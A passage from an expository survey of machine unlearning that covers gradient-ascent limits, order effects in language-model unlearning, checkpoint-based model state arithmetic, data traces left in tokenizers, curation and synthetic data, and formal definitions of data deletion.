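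When a model has more than one weight, there may be no good point at which to stop ascent. Ascent moves the weights only along the forgotten inputs, while deleting those inputs from the training data can also change the weights in other directions. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding ordinary training on retained data does not solve this. In a simplified version of logistic regression with correlated forget and retain sets, the combined method moves away from the retrained model from the start for some forget-set sizes, so stopping early cannot help.

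They also prove that a retrained model should be about as accurate on a randomly chosen forget set as on new test data. For 1,000 forgotten examples, the chance that the two accuracies differ by 5 percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. A method that keeps lowering accuracy on the forgotten examples will eventually push it below the retrained model's accuracy. In experiments with a small image classifier, most runs either barely changed the model or badly damaged it. Some runs that forgot ten random photographs looked successful, but only with the right learning rate and stopping point, which a developer would not know in advance.

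Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: locality, independence from the training history, and retrain equivalence. Their theorem proves this only for gradient ascent on a linear model. Unlike Radić and colleagues' median example, it does not cover every calculation a developer could make from the weights and the forget set.

The theorem also does not apply to methods that use retained data or certified procedures, which Yu and colleagues explicitly set aside. Even a local calculation can work if it uses the training history. In the original one-weight example, a developer who knows that B came last can reverse the halfway move by calculating 2 · 3 − 2 = 4. If B came first, the developer needs to know that stage A halved the effect of everything before it. B had added 1, so they subtract 0.5 from 4.5 and again get 4.

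### What the language models did

The experiments are more informative than the theorem because the unlearning runs were short. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on four datasets:

- 4,000 pairs of instructions and responses;
- 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, from the unlearning benchmark TOFU;
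- 8,000 solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, rewritten by GPT-4o;
- 4,500 refusals of unsafe questions, which also served as the forget set.

The other three stages always came in the order listed, while the refusals came first, second, third or last. This produced 20 models. Each then went through three kinds of local unlearning: gradient ascent, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) and SimNPO. NPO pushes less hard as the forgotten answers become less likely than they were in the original model. SimNPO also pushes less hard as those answers become less likely, but without comparing them with the original model. One pass through the forget set took about 35 steps.

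The forget score in the table is how much the average log probability of a standard refusal and 20 rephrasings falls after gradient ascent. The last row gives the difference between the largest and smallest change in GSM8K accuracy across the four orderings.

| Position of the refusals | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.893 | 14.851 | 0.475 | 5.330 | 0.119 |
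| Second | 5.341 | 7.203 | 0.330 | 10.082 | 1.368 |
| Third | 6.346 | 8.217 | 0.621 | 8.143 | 2.704 |
| Last | 0.178 | 2.920 | 0.146 | 0.547 | −0.855 |
| Range of GSM8K changes | 46.6 points | 12.1 points | 24.1 points | 57.2 points | 28.4 points |

For the smallest Llama model, a score of 7.893 means the refusals became about 2,700 times less likely on average, while 0.178 means only 1.2 times less likely. In the largest Qwen model, refusals learned last became more likely during an attempt to remove them.

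Yu and colleagues call this slow forgetting of recently learned material the recency effect. They report one exception, Qwen 1.5B with SimNPO, but their results contain another, Qwen 14B with SimNPO, so the effect appears in 13 of 15 combinations. They suggest that the model fits the refusals especially well because it was trained on them last, with the learning rate falling towards zero. In the one-weight example, the model trained on B last also fits B better, so its gradient is smaller and its first step is 0.1, compared with 0.25 for the other model.

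History-specific targets can't explain these differences, because all four histories have the same target. The forget set is a whole stage, and the remaining stages always come in the same order. Yu and colleagues also restarted the optimiser and learning-rate schedule at each stage. Replaying any of the four histories without the refusals therefore means training on instructions, then invented authors, then mathematics. This should produce the same model each time, apart from random variation between seeds.

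Even so, the differences in the table do not by themselves show that unlearning failed. Models with different starting points need different changes to reach the same target. If the retrained model solved 50% of the GSM8K problems, a model that started at 40% should gain 10 points and one that started at 60% should lose 10. The reported changes do not show how far apart the models ended up, and Yu and colleagues did not train the three-stage model needed to measure how far each was from the target. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy rose by between 12 and 36 points in all four orderings, so the spread there does not come from varying amounts of damage.

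Pairs that started with similar predictions provide better evidence. In both the 1B and 8B Llama models, Yu and colleagues found two orderings with nearly identical initial predictions on the refusals and on the retained questions they tracked. These pairs diverged within a few steps of unlearning, although they had a common target. The recency effect is further evidence, because a model that learned the refusals last usually lost the least, even though it probably needed to lose more of them.

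Yu and colleagues repeated the Qwen 1.5B experiment with four seeds. The confidence intervals for each ordering were narrow during the first few steps and then widened, so the early differences are unlikely to be seed noise. Differences late in a run are harder to attribute to the ordering.

A smaller experiment tested whether unlearning one phrasing also removes another. Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on three responses to each of 40 unsafe prompts: a refusal and two ways of starting to comply. They tried all six possible training orders, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the compliant phrasings. When the model had learned that phrasing first, both compliant phrasings became less likely than the refusal. In the other four orders, only the chosen phrasing became less likely.

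Deleting that phrasing from the six histories leaves two targets, because the other two responses can come in either order. Three histories lead to each target. Within each group of three, one model lost both phrasings and two lost only one, so the order of the retained stages cannot explain this difference either. A developer who wants a safe model might prefer that it lose both phrasings, but a model retrained without the deleted phrasing would still have trained on the other one.

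The experiments therefore support the claim that a fixed local recipe can affect models differently even if they should all become the same model, but not the stronger claim of impossibility. A developer who uses such a recipe needs to account for when the model learned the forget set.

### Using checkpoints from before the deletion

The most direct way to use the history is to replay it, but the earlier F first appeared, the more training must be repeated. In Abdullah X's experiments with a model of 160 million parameters, deleting only late examples meant repeating 41% of the training steps. Deleting examples from the middle meant repeating 80%, and deleting examples from the start meant repeating all of them. The deleted examples all came from a single stage. To delete pretraining data from a released model, the developer would also have to repeat every later stage.

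Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use an old checkpoint without repeating the stages after it. Their method, model state arithmetic (MSA), works as follows:

1. Take a checkpoint θ₀ from before the model saw F.
2. Fine-tune it on F to get θ₁, and calculate the forget vector θ₁ − θ₀.
3. Subtract a multiple α of this vector from the weights of the final model.

The developer can also fine-tune the checkpoint on a sample of retained data, usually the same size as the forget set, and add a multiple of the resulting weight change. The basic method still needs gradients only on the forget set, but computes them at a checkpoint that has not yet learned it. Unlike certified rewinding, it does not retrain on the retained data and has no proof of closeness.

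In the one-weight example, if B came last, fine-tuning on B moves the checkpoint from 4 to 3, so the forget vector is −1. Subtracting it from the final weight of 3 gives the correct answer, 4. If B came first, fine-tuning moves the checkpoint from 0 to 1, so the forget vector is 1. Subtracting all of it from the final weight of 4.5 gives 3.5, which is too low because stage A had already halved B's effect. Subtracting half of it (α = 0.5) gives 4. The forget vector has the right direction in both cases, unlike gradient ascent, which moved the weight the wrong way when B came first. However, the vector's correct length depends on the later training.

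Rezaei and colleagues tested MSA on OLMo-2-7B, an open model with public checkpoints. They took a checkpoint pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), fine-tuned it on TOFU's 200 invented authors, and then tried to remove 20 of them. GPT-4o compared each answer with the true answer, several false ones, and the answer from a model retrained without those 20 authors. The table includes RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal activations on the forget set.

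| Model | No longer gives the forgotten answer | Matches the retrained model's answer | Keeps knowledge of other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 19% | 14% | 94% |
| MSA, checkpoint just before TOFU | 84% | 42% | 82% |
| MSA, checkpoint at 3,859 billion tokens | 82% | 45% | 83% |
| MSA, checkpoint at 500 billion tokens | 78% | 31% | 64% |
| NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% |
| RMU | 92% | 8% | 94% |

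RMU looks best if the aim is only to forget some authors and remember the others. It rarely matches the retrained model because it often refuses to answer, while a model that was never trained on an author makes something up. MSA comes closer, but its best result is 45%. Some of that shortfall may be unavoidable, since a second model retrained with another seed might give different made-up answers. Rezaei and colleagues did not report how often two retrained models agree.

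The advantage is clearer when the right answers are real facts. The RESTOR benchmark trains a model on false statements about well-known people and other entities, then tests whether unlearning restores its earlier knowledge. For Llama-3.1-8B, this training lowered accuracy from 64.80% to 44.31%. MSA brought it back to 63.95%, while the next best method reached 49.19%. For OLMo, accuracy fell from 49.76% to 37.60%, and MSA restored it to 47.80% with the nearest checkpoint and 45.67% with the one from 3.5 trillion tokens earlier.

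Rezaei and colleagues also tested what happens when more training follows the forget set, a case that Yu and colleagues' work makes important. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of web text. They trained their reference model, which is the history-specific target, on TOFU without the forgotten authors and then on the same web text. The later training alone erased much of the forgotten material. Before any unlearning, the model no longer gave the true answer to 48% of the questions, compared with 5% when TOFU came last.

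They then compared the unlearned and reference models with a statistical test in which a small p-value means the two behave differently. With a checkpoint from just before TOFU, the p-value was 0.70. With a checkpoint from after TOFU but before the web text, it was about one in a billion. In a further experiment, they trained a model on TOFU, then web text, then TOFU again, and compared it with a reference model whose training left out the forgotten authors both times. Only checkpoints from before the first round of TOFU gave p-values above 0.0001.

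This requirement limits the method, because if the examples to be forgotten are scattered through the pretraining data, the last checkpoint before any of them may be almost untrained. Rezaei and colleagues deleted only data that they had added after pretraining, and on TOFU, using the checkpoint at 500 billion tokens already made the model lose a good deal of knowledge about other authors.

Choosing α is another difficulty. For the TOFU tests, Rezaei and colleagues tried at least 15 combinations of settings and picked the one with the best score on held-out questions, which was partly based on agreement with the retrained model. They tuned the competing methods the same way, so the comparison is reasonable. But a developer who needs unlearning because retraining is too expensive has no retrained model to tune against.

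Poor settings or an old checkpoint can also remove too much. On a benchmark that removes four books, an attack that tries to tell forgotten books from unseen ones scored 0.45 against the retrained model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.37 after MSA with the nearest checkpoint and 0.04 with the checkpoint at 2,207 billion tokens. Rezaei and colleagues count any score below 0.45 as success, but a score of 0.04 means the forgotten books look even less familiar than unseen ones, so an attacker could identify them by reversing the attack's guesses.

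### When early data decides a later stage

Replaying the recorded stages assumes that the developer would have chosen the same stages without F. Suppose the pretraining data includes a company's customer-service archive with many polite refusals of improper requests. The developer plans a safety stage and a mathematics stage, and would prefer to put mathematics last because later training tends to weaken the effects of earlier training. They will do this only if the model still refuses at least 90% of harmful test requests afterwards. Otherwise, they will put the safety stage last.

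With the archive in the pretraining data, the model refuses 94% of the requests after both stages, so the developer releases the version that trained on mathematics last. The company then withdraws its archive. Without the archive, pretraining would have done less to teach the model to refuse, and the results in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* suggest that the mathematics stage would have erased more of the refusals. In this example, the refusal rate would have been 81%.

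Replaying the recorded stages gives a model that refuses 81% of harmful requests, and the developer's 90% rule would have rejected that model. A full-pipeline rerun applies the rule again and puts safety last. No checkpoint or log from the original run contains the rerun's model, because the developer never trained on mathematics and then safety. A forget vector for the archive would not reverse the order of the two stages either. If the developer chose the order by judgement and never wrote down the 90% rule, they may be unable to work out which model they would have released.

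## What if the deleted data left traces outside the model's weights?

A record can influence other things besides the order of training stages without adding anything to the training loss. Suppose Alice has a web page about living with a rare illness, with 20,480 words in 500 short entries, each signed with an unusual username. A developer uses the page while building a language model, and Alice later asks the developer to delete it. According to *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019), a paper on data management, deletion must be "permanent and deep", meaning that it has to affect everything that depends on the data. Fixed-setting retraining doesn't meet this requirement because it changes only the weights.

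### Constants and selected features

Pipelines often rescale their inputs, for example by dividing the length of each page by the average length. If 1,000 pages average 500 words, deleting Alice's 20,480-word page lowers the average to 480. The developer can calculate this from the old average, without rereading the other pages. But training fitted the weights to inputs on the old scale, so the developer also has to rerun every later stage.

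Anyone who sees both averages can work out that the deleted page had 20,480 words. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues describe this as a differencing attack on an exact sum in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026). Keeping the old average doesn't prevent the leak, because someone who knows the other 999 lengths can calculate Alice's from it. With a billion pages, though, her page would move the average by only 0.00002 words, and rounding would hide the change.

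Feature selection has a cut-off, so one record can have a larger effect. If a filter uses the 10,000 most informative words, Alice's page may determine which word ranks 10,000th. Stored counts let the developer rank the words again, as Cao and Yang did for Zozzle, but if the list changes, the developer has to refit the filter. The list can also reveal a rare word that appeared often on only one page. Researchers have measured this kind of leak in tokenizers, which select strings in a similar way.

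### The tokenizer

A tokenizer splits text into the tokens that a language model reads. Most developers build one with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. Suppose a string must appear about 400 times to become a token. Alice's username appears 500 times on her page and almost nowhere else, so her page makes it a token.

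A Reddit user's data left a trace in OpenAI's tokenizers, which contain the token "davidjl", according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025). Companies publish their tokenizers to let customers check how many tokens they are paying for, so anyone can search the vocabulary.

Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, use a threshold model to explain which tokens give a source away. Let f be the number of times the source uses a string, B the number of times the string appears in the rest of the training data, and θ the cut-off. Then

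Pr[the token exists, if the source was used] = Pr[B ≥ θ − f], and

Pr[the token exists, if the source was not used] = Pr[B ≥ θ].

For the word "because", the probability is practically one whether or not the developer used Alice's page, so the token is no evidence either way. For Alice's username, the probability is one if the developer used her page and close to zero otherwise.

Tong and colleagues tested the leak on 4,133 websites with about 1.7 million pages. They built tokenizers from a random half of the sites and tried to tell which sites they had used. In their best attack, they built 96 more tokenizers, some with the site in question and some without, and compared the unusual tokens. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the size of a recent OpenAI tokenizer, the attack had an AUC of 0.771, meaning a site in the training data had a 77.1% chance of scoring higher than one outside it.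 Jain and colleagues raised the AUC to 0.875 with 20 extra tokenizers by giving more weight to rare tokens. Their attack found 36.8% of the used sites while wrongly flagging 1% of the unused ones.

These results probably overstate the risk to a typical page. The sites averaged about 400 pages each, and a string didn't have to be very frequent to become a token. When Jain and colleagues removed every token that occurred fewer than 256 times in the training data, about 115,000 of the 200,000 tokens were lost. A commercial tokenizer built from far more text would have a higher frequency cut-off, so fewer sources could make a string common enough to become a token. But larger vocabularies lower the cut-off, and they leaked more in these tests.

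The developer can rebuild the tokenizer without Alice's page using fairly little compute. But the new vocabulary would split text differently, and the language model's weights fit the old tokens, so the developer would have to train the model again from scratch. Fixed-setting retraining keeps the old vocabulary, so the resulting model has an entry for Alice's username but no training text that shows how people use it.

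Deleting only the telltale tokens leaves a different trace. In Jain and colleagues' tests, the deletion lowered the AUC of their original attack to 0.548, but an attacker who knew about it reached 0.694 by examining how the tokenizer now split the site's text into fragments. A tokenizer built without the site would have used those vocabulary slots for other strings.

The order in which BPE merged the strings reveals the overall mix of data, though it is almost useless for detecting single sites. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this order to estimate that 39% of the data behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English. If a developer deleted a whole language but kept the tokenizer, the merge order might still show how much of the data had been in that language.

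### Data that only guided the choice of other data

A quality filter may learn from pages that people rated as good and then score billions of others. Let S(P, G) be the training data that a filter selects from a pool P after learning from the guide examples G. If Alice's page is in G but not in P, fixed-setting retraining uses S(P, G) again, so the training data stays the same. A full-pipeline rerun uses S(P, G\F), which may drop some pages and add others that the original filter rejected. D\F is then the wrong dataset for the rerun, because D itself would have been different. The developer can build the right dataset only if they kept the rejected pages or can collect them again.

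In *Curation Leaks*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) showed that guide data can leak even if the model never trains on it. They used two methods to select from 12.8 million public images with the help of private ones. One method scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image. If a public image has a similarity of 0.9 to a patient's scan and 0.6 to the next closest private image, deleting the scan lowers the public image's score from 0.9 to 0.6. A developer who has stored the similarities can update the scores quickly, but still has to train the model on the new selection. The other method, TRAK, averages each public image's estimated influence across all the private images.

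With the closest-match method, many private images had no effect because they were not the closest match to any public image. In one medical dataset, this was true of 98.28% of them. But Wahdany and colleagues could identify every private image that did have an effect, using only the list of selected public images. TRAK leaked very little when the private dataset was large, but it did leak when the dataset was small, as is common in medicine.

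They also designed an attack on the final model. The attacker adds an image to the public pool that closely resembles a private one and gives it an odd caption, such as "ratatouille". If the private image is in the guide data, the pipeline selects the planted one, and the trained model begins to associate similar pictures with ratatouille. Five planted images left a measurable signal among a million training images. With 100 private satellite images and the closest-match method, the attack found 21.4% of those used while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In these tests, Wahdany and colleagues counted only whether the pipeline selected the planted images, and did not train a model each time. They had checked separately that odd captions leave a signal.

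Removing the most exposed private images did not solve the problem, because others became exposed. When the private image closest to a public image is removed, the next closest determines that public image's score.

### Synthetic data and student models

Suppose the developer trained its previous model on Alice's page, then used that model to generate a million practice questions for the new one. Some questions may repeat details that the old model memorised, but a search of the new training data for her page would find nothing. Unlearning the old model now would not change the existing questions. The developer can throw out those that mention Alice, but reading the rest will not show which ones her page affected. To remove its influence from the questions, the developer would have to retrain the old model without the page and generate them all again. The results on curation make a leak through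 synthetic data plausible, since those models were not trained on the private data either, but they do not measure leakage through synthetic data.

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, so a training record can influence the student through the teacher. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) extends SISA, which splits training data among separate models, to distillation. If every teacher contributes to every label, changing one teacher means retraining the whole student. Its method, PURGE, gives each of N student models its own teachers and introduces them one at a time. After a deletion, the developer retrains only the student model that learned from the affected teacher, starting from the point where that teacher was introduced. This is at least N times faster than retraining all the student models.

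*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) distills an unlearned model into a new student to make heuristic unlearning harder to reverse. In one experiment, a teacher model learned Korean and English, and then a heuristic suppressed its Korean. A student with random initial weights learned from the teacher's outputs on text in both languages. This can suit a developer who wants to remove an ability. But the student still processed the Korean text, so a developer who used this method to remove Alice's page from a model would have to keep using the page after she had asked them to delete it.

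### Leaving no trace

The definitions of unlearning in earlier sections compare models. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, compare two histories of a whole system. Their definition has three parties: the data collector X, the person Y who requests deletion, and the environment Z, which is everyone else. In the real world, Y gives X some data and later asks X to delete it. In the ideal world, Y stays silent throughout. X complies if every test T satisfies

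|Pr[T(state of X, view of Z) = 1 in the real world] − Pr[T(state of X, view of Z) = 1 in the ideal world]| ≤ ε(λ).

The state of X is everything in its memory, and the view of Z is everything that other people have received. The allowance ε(λ) becomes negligible as the security parameter λ grows. So once X has processed the request, it must be impossible to tell from its memory, or from anything other people have received, that Alice ever shared her page.

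All the traces described above count against the developer, including metadata such as the marker some databases leave where a deleted entry used to be. Rebuilding the whole pipeline after the request is not enough, because other people have already downloaded the old tokenizer and model. The developer can comply only if nothing they release depends noticeably on any one person's data.

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their definition rules out sharing or selling user data. They therefore offer a conditional version for collectors whose partners also delete on request, such as a small storage company that rents space from a larger one. Both versions in effect require developers to track where they use each person's data.

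### Deletion as control

In *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) object that no public message board could meet this standard, because people read posts before their authors delete them. Their alternative, deletion-as-control, lets a company use Alice's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, her data may affect what the company stores and does only through what other people did in response to it.

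Formally, a controller C starts with random bits R and interacts with Alice and everyone else until it has processed her request. Call its final state s, and let q be the list of messages that everyone else sent to it. Now run C again without Alice and replay q exactly, with random bits R′ that a simulator chooses after seeing q, R and s. C satisfies (ε, δ)-deletion-as-control if some simulator works for every possible behaviour of Alice and the others, so that

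1. R′ and R are (ε, δ)-close in distribution, in the same sense as in (ε, δ)-unlearning, and
2. the replay ends in the state s with probability at least 1 − δ.

In other words, there must be a plausible explanation for C's state that does not involve Alice. Suppose C starts with a random digit, adds every number it receives and keeps only the last digit of the total. If C starts at 5, Alice sends 4 and Bob sends 3, the state is 2. Without Alice, C would have reached the same state by starting at 9. Since C is as likely to start at 9 as at 5, it complies without doing anything.

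Noise in differentially private training works in much the same way, so a developer who has trained one private model can discard the data and ignore all later deletion requests. But the guarantee protects individuals, not large groups, so the developer could keep a useful model even if everyone in the dataset asked for deletion.

BPE makes no random choices that could explain Alice's token. A developer who retrains the model but keeps the tokenizer violates deletion-as-control, because a replay without her page would not produce that vocabulary. Rerunning the full pipeline complies, even if other people still have copies of the old tokenizer. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues confirm that retraining satisfies the definition if the remaining dataset is the only other state the developer stores.

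The table applies both definitions to ordinary practices. It assumes that Alice's page affected the tokenizer and the synthetic text.

| Practice | Garg and colleagues | Cohen, Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Store private files, then erase them and their metadata | Permitted | Permitted |
| Run a public message board and remove posts on request | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Release one differentially private model and ignore requests | Permitted, within ε and δ | Permitted, within ε and δ |
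| Release a tokenizer and model, then rebuild both without Alice's page | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Retrain the model but keep the old tokenizer | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Keep synthetic text from the developer's own earlier model | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Collect synthetic text that another company made with the released model | Forbidden | Permitted |

The last row follows from how the replay treats outsiders. If Bob copies Alice's entries to his own page, his messages stay in q, so the developer may keep his copy. Synthetic text from another company also stays in q. A developer could exploit this by paying a contractor to generate the text.

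An even looser definition, by Godin and Lamontagne, lets a company keep any information that other people already have. Cohen, Smith and colleagues point out that a company could then avoid deletion by publishing everything it stores. For example, a developer could keep Alice's token by releasing the tokenizer.

It is also hard to check a pipeline one stage at a time. Cohen, Smith and colleagues prove only that certain compliant systems still comply when run in parallel. In a training pipeline, each stage uses the results of earlier ones, so proving that the tokenizer, the filter and the model each comply does not prove that the whole pipeline does.

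### Can a developer rerun a human decision?

Suppose an engineer reads sample outputs, notices Alice's username and decides to strip all usernames from the training data. The developer has no stored count that shows how her page led to this decision. The engineer can't forget the username and decide again, and a colleague might choose differently for reasons unrelated to her page. If a full-pipeline rerun must include this decision, nobody can be certain what model it would produce. Alice also wouldn't want the developer to undo the decision.

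One answer is for the developer to specify which steps of the pipeline it promises to rerun. Under deletion-as-control, this means deciding whether the engineer belongs to the controller or to everyone else. If the engineer is an outsider, the instruction to strip usernames is one of the messages in q, so the replay repeats it. Under Garg and colleagues' definition, treating the engineer as an outsider does not help, because the view of Z would then include the sample outputs. Specifying the steps makes the target definite, but a developer could leave out every inconvenient one. Requiring the promise to cover all automated steps would at least prevent a developer from excluding the tokenizer, the filter or the hyperparameter tuning that Suriyakumar and Wilson showed can break a guarantee.

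Another answer is to limit how much information about any one record can reach the engineer. If the engineer sees only differentially private results, the guarantee covers any decision based on them, however the engineer reaches it. As with private tuning, the ε of each decision adds to that of the unlearning method, so four decisions at 0.1 each and an unlearning method at 0.5 give a total of 0.9. But the engineer then cannot read raw outputs, which is how people notice many problems.

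The same approach works for automated steps. When Wahdany and colleagues added noise to curation with 1,000 private images, at ε = 10, the share of private images they could detect fell from 98.4% to 1.1% for the closest-match method and from 100% to 1.7% for TRAK, compared with 1% for guessing. The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest, since ε = 10 allows one image to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. For tokenizers, Jain and colleagues did not test adding noise to the counts during training, and none of the defences they tested reduced the success of attacks on large vocabularies to the level of guessing. Suriyakumar and Wilson suggest a similar arrangement for neural networks, with private training for the layers that extract features and certified removal for a simple model on top.

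The developer can also base these decisions on other data, such as text they wrote themselves or licensed permanently. They have to train trial models on this separate data as well as test on it, because if the engineer tests a model that trained on Alice's page, her page can still affect the decision through the model. Choices that work on the separate data may work less well on the real data. The people behind the separate data also take on a risk, because the final model can reveal whose data was used, and the developer can't undo the decisions if those people change their minds.

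## Is the retrained model the right thing to aim at?

A developer who reruns the whole pipeline without the forget set meets the usual standard exactly. Some researchers object to this standard for two reasons. Retraining can expose people's data, including data from people who never asked for deletion. And for some purposes, such as removing an attacker's influence, the retrained model is the wrong target.

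### Requests that depend on the published model

Most guarantees assume that people decide what to delete without looking at the model. But *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) points out that people may want their data deleted because of what a published model reveals about them. For example, if security researchers publish an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, many of those people may ask for deletion. Gupta and colleagues call such requests adaptive and show that they can break the guarantee of SISA, a method that splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each.

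Their example is a dataset that contains every example twice, split at random into three shards. The model for each shard is a lookup table that returns the recorded label for any example in its shard and a blank for everything else. The three models then vote. For about two-thirds of the pairs, the two copies land in different shards, so two models return the label and the vote is correct. If both copies land in the same shard, the other two models return blanks and outvote the label.

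Suppose the vote is right for 200 of 300 pairs, and someone who can see the votes asks to delete exactly those 200. SISA retrains the shards without them but leaves the other 100 pairs where they were. Each of these has both copies in one shard, so the vote is wrong on every remaining example. Retraining from scratch would split the data again and get about 67 of the 100 pairs right. The chance that a new split would keep both copies together for all 100 pairs is (1/3)¹⁰⁰, so with a small δ, ε would have to be about 110.

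SISA fails here because the requests depended on the random split, and SISA kept using that split. Deterministic methods don't have this problem, and neither do methods that draw all their randomness after the request arrives. Gupta and colleagues put the Newton-step methods in this group. That is right for Sekhari and colleagues' version, which adds fresh noise after the step, but not for Guo and colleagues' version, which draws its noise during training and keeps it.

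Once the features are fixed, the written models of Bhattacharjee and colleagues involve no random choices, so they match retraining for any sequence of requests. That would no longer hold if the features came from randomly chosen training images, because someone who saw which images the developer chose could request deletion of only the others. The chosen images would then all stay, whereas retraining would involve a new random choice.

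SISA can also be repaired by making its published votes differentially private. Gupta and colleagues prove that its guarantee then holds under adaptive requests, with somewhat worse parameters. The privacy must protect the random choices made in training, not the training data. In their tests on three image datasets, less noise than the theorem requires was enough to defeat their attack, and it reduced accuracy only a little.

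These repairs make the result match retraining, but *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) shows that a perfect match can still reveal a deleted record. Suppose a company publishes the sum of three people's numbers. Two of the numbers are −2 and 2, and Alice's is either −1 or 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does.

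| | Alice's number is −1 | Alice's number is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First published sum | −1 | 1 |
| Numbers deleted | −2 and −1 | 1 and 2 |
| Sum after deletion | 2 | −2 |

The company deletes Alice's number in both cases and correctly adds up the remaining numbers. But anyone who knows how people react can work out her number from the second sum, without having seen the first sum or the requests. Her number affected who else left, and therefore which numbers remained.

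Chourasia and Shah describe a more realistic version. An observer learns from a published model that a certain person was in the training data, and many members of that person's group then ask for deletion. An observer who notices how little the new model reflects that group can infer that the person belonged to it. Chourasia and Shah also prove that with a longer series of requests, an observer can identify a record deleted at step i from a single later release with probability at least 1 − (1/2)^(i−3), which is 99.2% at step 10. This holds even for a method that matches retraining exactly under adaptive requests.

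Another weakness is that (ε, δ)-unlearning compares one release at a time. Suppose a developer secretly keeps one bit of Alice's deleted record and adds a coin flip to every later model. The flip matches her bit 54% of the time, whereas with retraining it would be fair. Each release satisfies the definition with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. But after 1,000 releases, there is a more than 99% chance that most of the flips match Alice's bit. Chourasia and Shah prove that something like this is possible for every ε above zero. They therefore forbid deletion methods from keeping any hidden information that depends on the data.

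They also replace the reference. Their definition compares the model after deletion with the output of some procedure π, which receives the original dataset with the deleted record replaced by another. The procedure may depend on how people choose their requests, but it never receives the deleted record or any request that the record prompted. The published sum does not meet this definition because no π can produce both 2 and −2 without access to Alice's number.

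To meet this definition, a developer also has to protect the people who remain. If a published model reveals a lot about someone's record, other people can react to it, and their reactions will leave traces after the record is gone. Chourasia and Shah prove that some privacy for existing records is necessary and that differential privacy is sufficient. If deletion has a privacy loss of ε₁ for requests fixed in advance, and each model has a privacy loss of ε₂ for the records that remain, then the total for people who have seen p models is

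ε₁ + p · ε₂.

With ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.05, someone who has seen ten models faces a total of 0.6. (Chourasia and Shah use a variant of differential privacy, so these values are not directly comparable with the ε of other methods.)

These results are worst cases. The people in the examples follow a rule that the observer knows, and neither paper uses real deletion requests. In a model trained on millions of records, one person's data would rarely prompt enough other deletions for an observer to notice.

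### Comparing the old model with the new one

Chourasia and Shah consider only observers who see what the developer releases after the deletion. They argue that the right to be forgotten does not cover information published before the request. But people who downloaded the old model can compare it with the new one.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much such a comparison reveals. They fitted 256 small ridge-regression models that overfit their data, then used their exact method to delete a random tenth of the data from each. An attack to pick out the deleted images did no better than chance when it had only the new model. With both the original and new models, its AUC was 0.953 for a batch of 250 deletions and 0.9998 for a single deletion. For batches of 250, the AUC ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 across different datasets and image features.

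The attack works because, in the formula for exact deletion, the difference between the old and new weights is a sum of terms, one for each deleted image, and each term contains that image's features. An attacker who has candidate images can check which of them fit the difference. Deleting in batches makes this harder, but these results suggest that a batch of 250 doesn't help much.

The models overfit by design, so the figures may be higher than for a model that overfits less. Releasing only the predicted class brought the attack close to chance on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

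This is all consistent with the guarantee of exact deletion, which covers only the new model and does not include hiding the request. A developer who also wants to conceal who asked for deletion has to add noise that covers both releases together. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this.

One could also argue that the risk is the requester's to take. Alice may know that her deletion could draw attention to her record and still prefer that the company stop using it. This argument works only if the deletion exposes no one else.

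### People who never asked for deletion

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues show that deleting one person's data can reveal another person's. Suppose a company publishes the median of 23 numbers. Ten people gave 0, twelve gave 1, and Bob gave either 0.25 or 0.75. The median is the 12th number in order, which is 1 whatever Bob gave. Alice, who gave 1, then asks the company to delete her number. That leaves 22 numbers, and the company publishes the lower of the middle two, which is Bob's.

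The median could be to blame for this, since publishing it often reveals somebody's exact number even without deletions. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues therefore construct a task that a developer can do privately once, but not repeatedly as people leave the dataset. The developer has to give approximate answers to questions such as "How many people in this group are in the dataset?" The questions come in batches, and the number of marked entries in the dataset determines which batch the developer has to answer.

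Answering one batch with enough noise protects everyone. However, an attacker who controls the marked entries can delete them one by one. As their number falls, retraining answers one batch after another, until the attacker has answers to all the questions. If the answers are reasonably accurate, they reveal almost every remaining record. The number of entries the attacker must control has to grow with the size of the dataset, but it can grow as slowly as one likes. (This version gives the single release a weaker privacy guarantee than usual. With stricter values of ε and δ, the number of entries has to grow faster than log(1/δ)/ε².)

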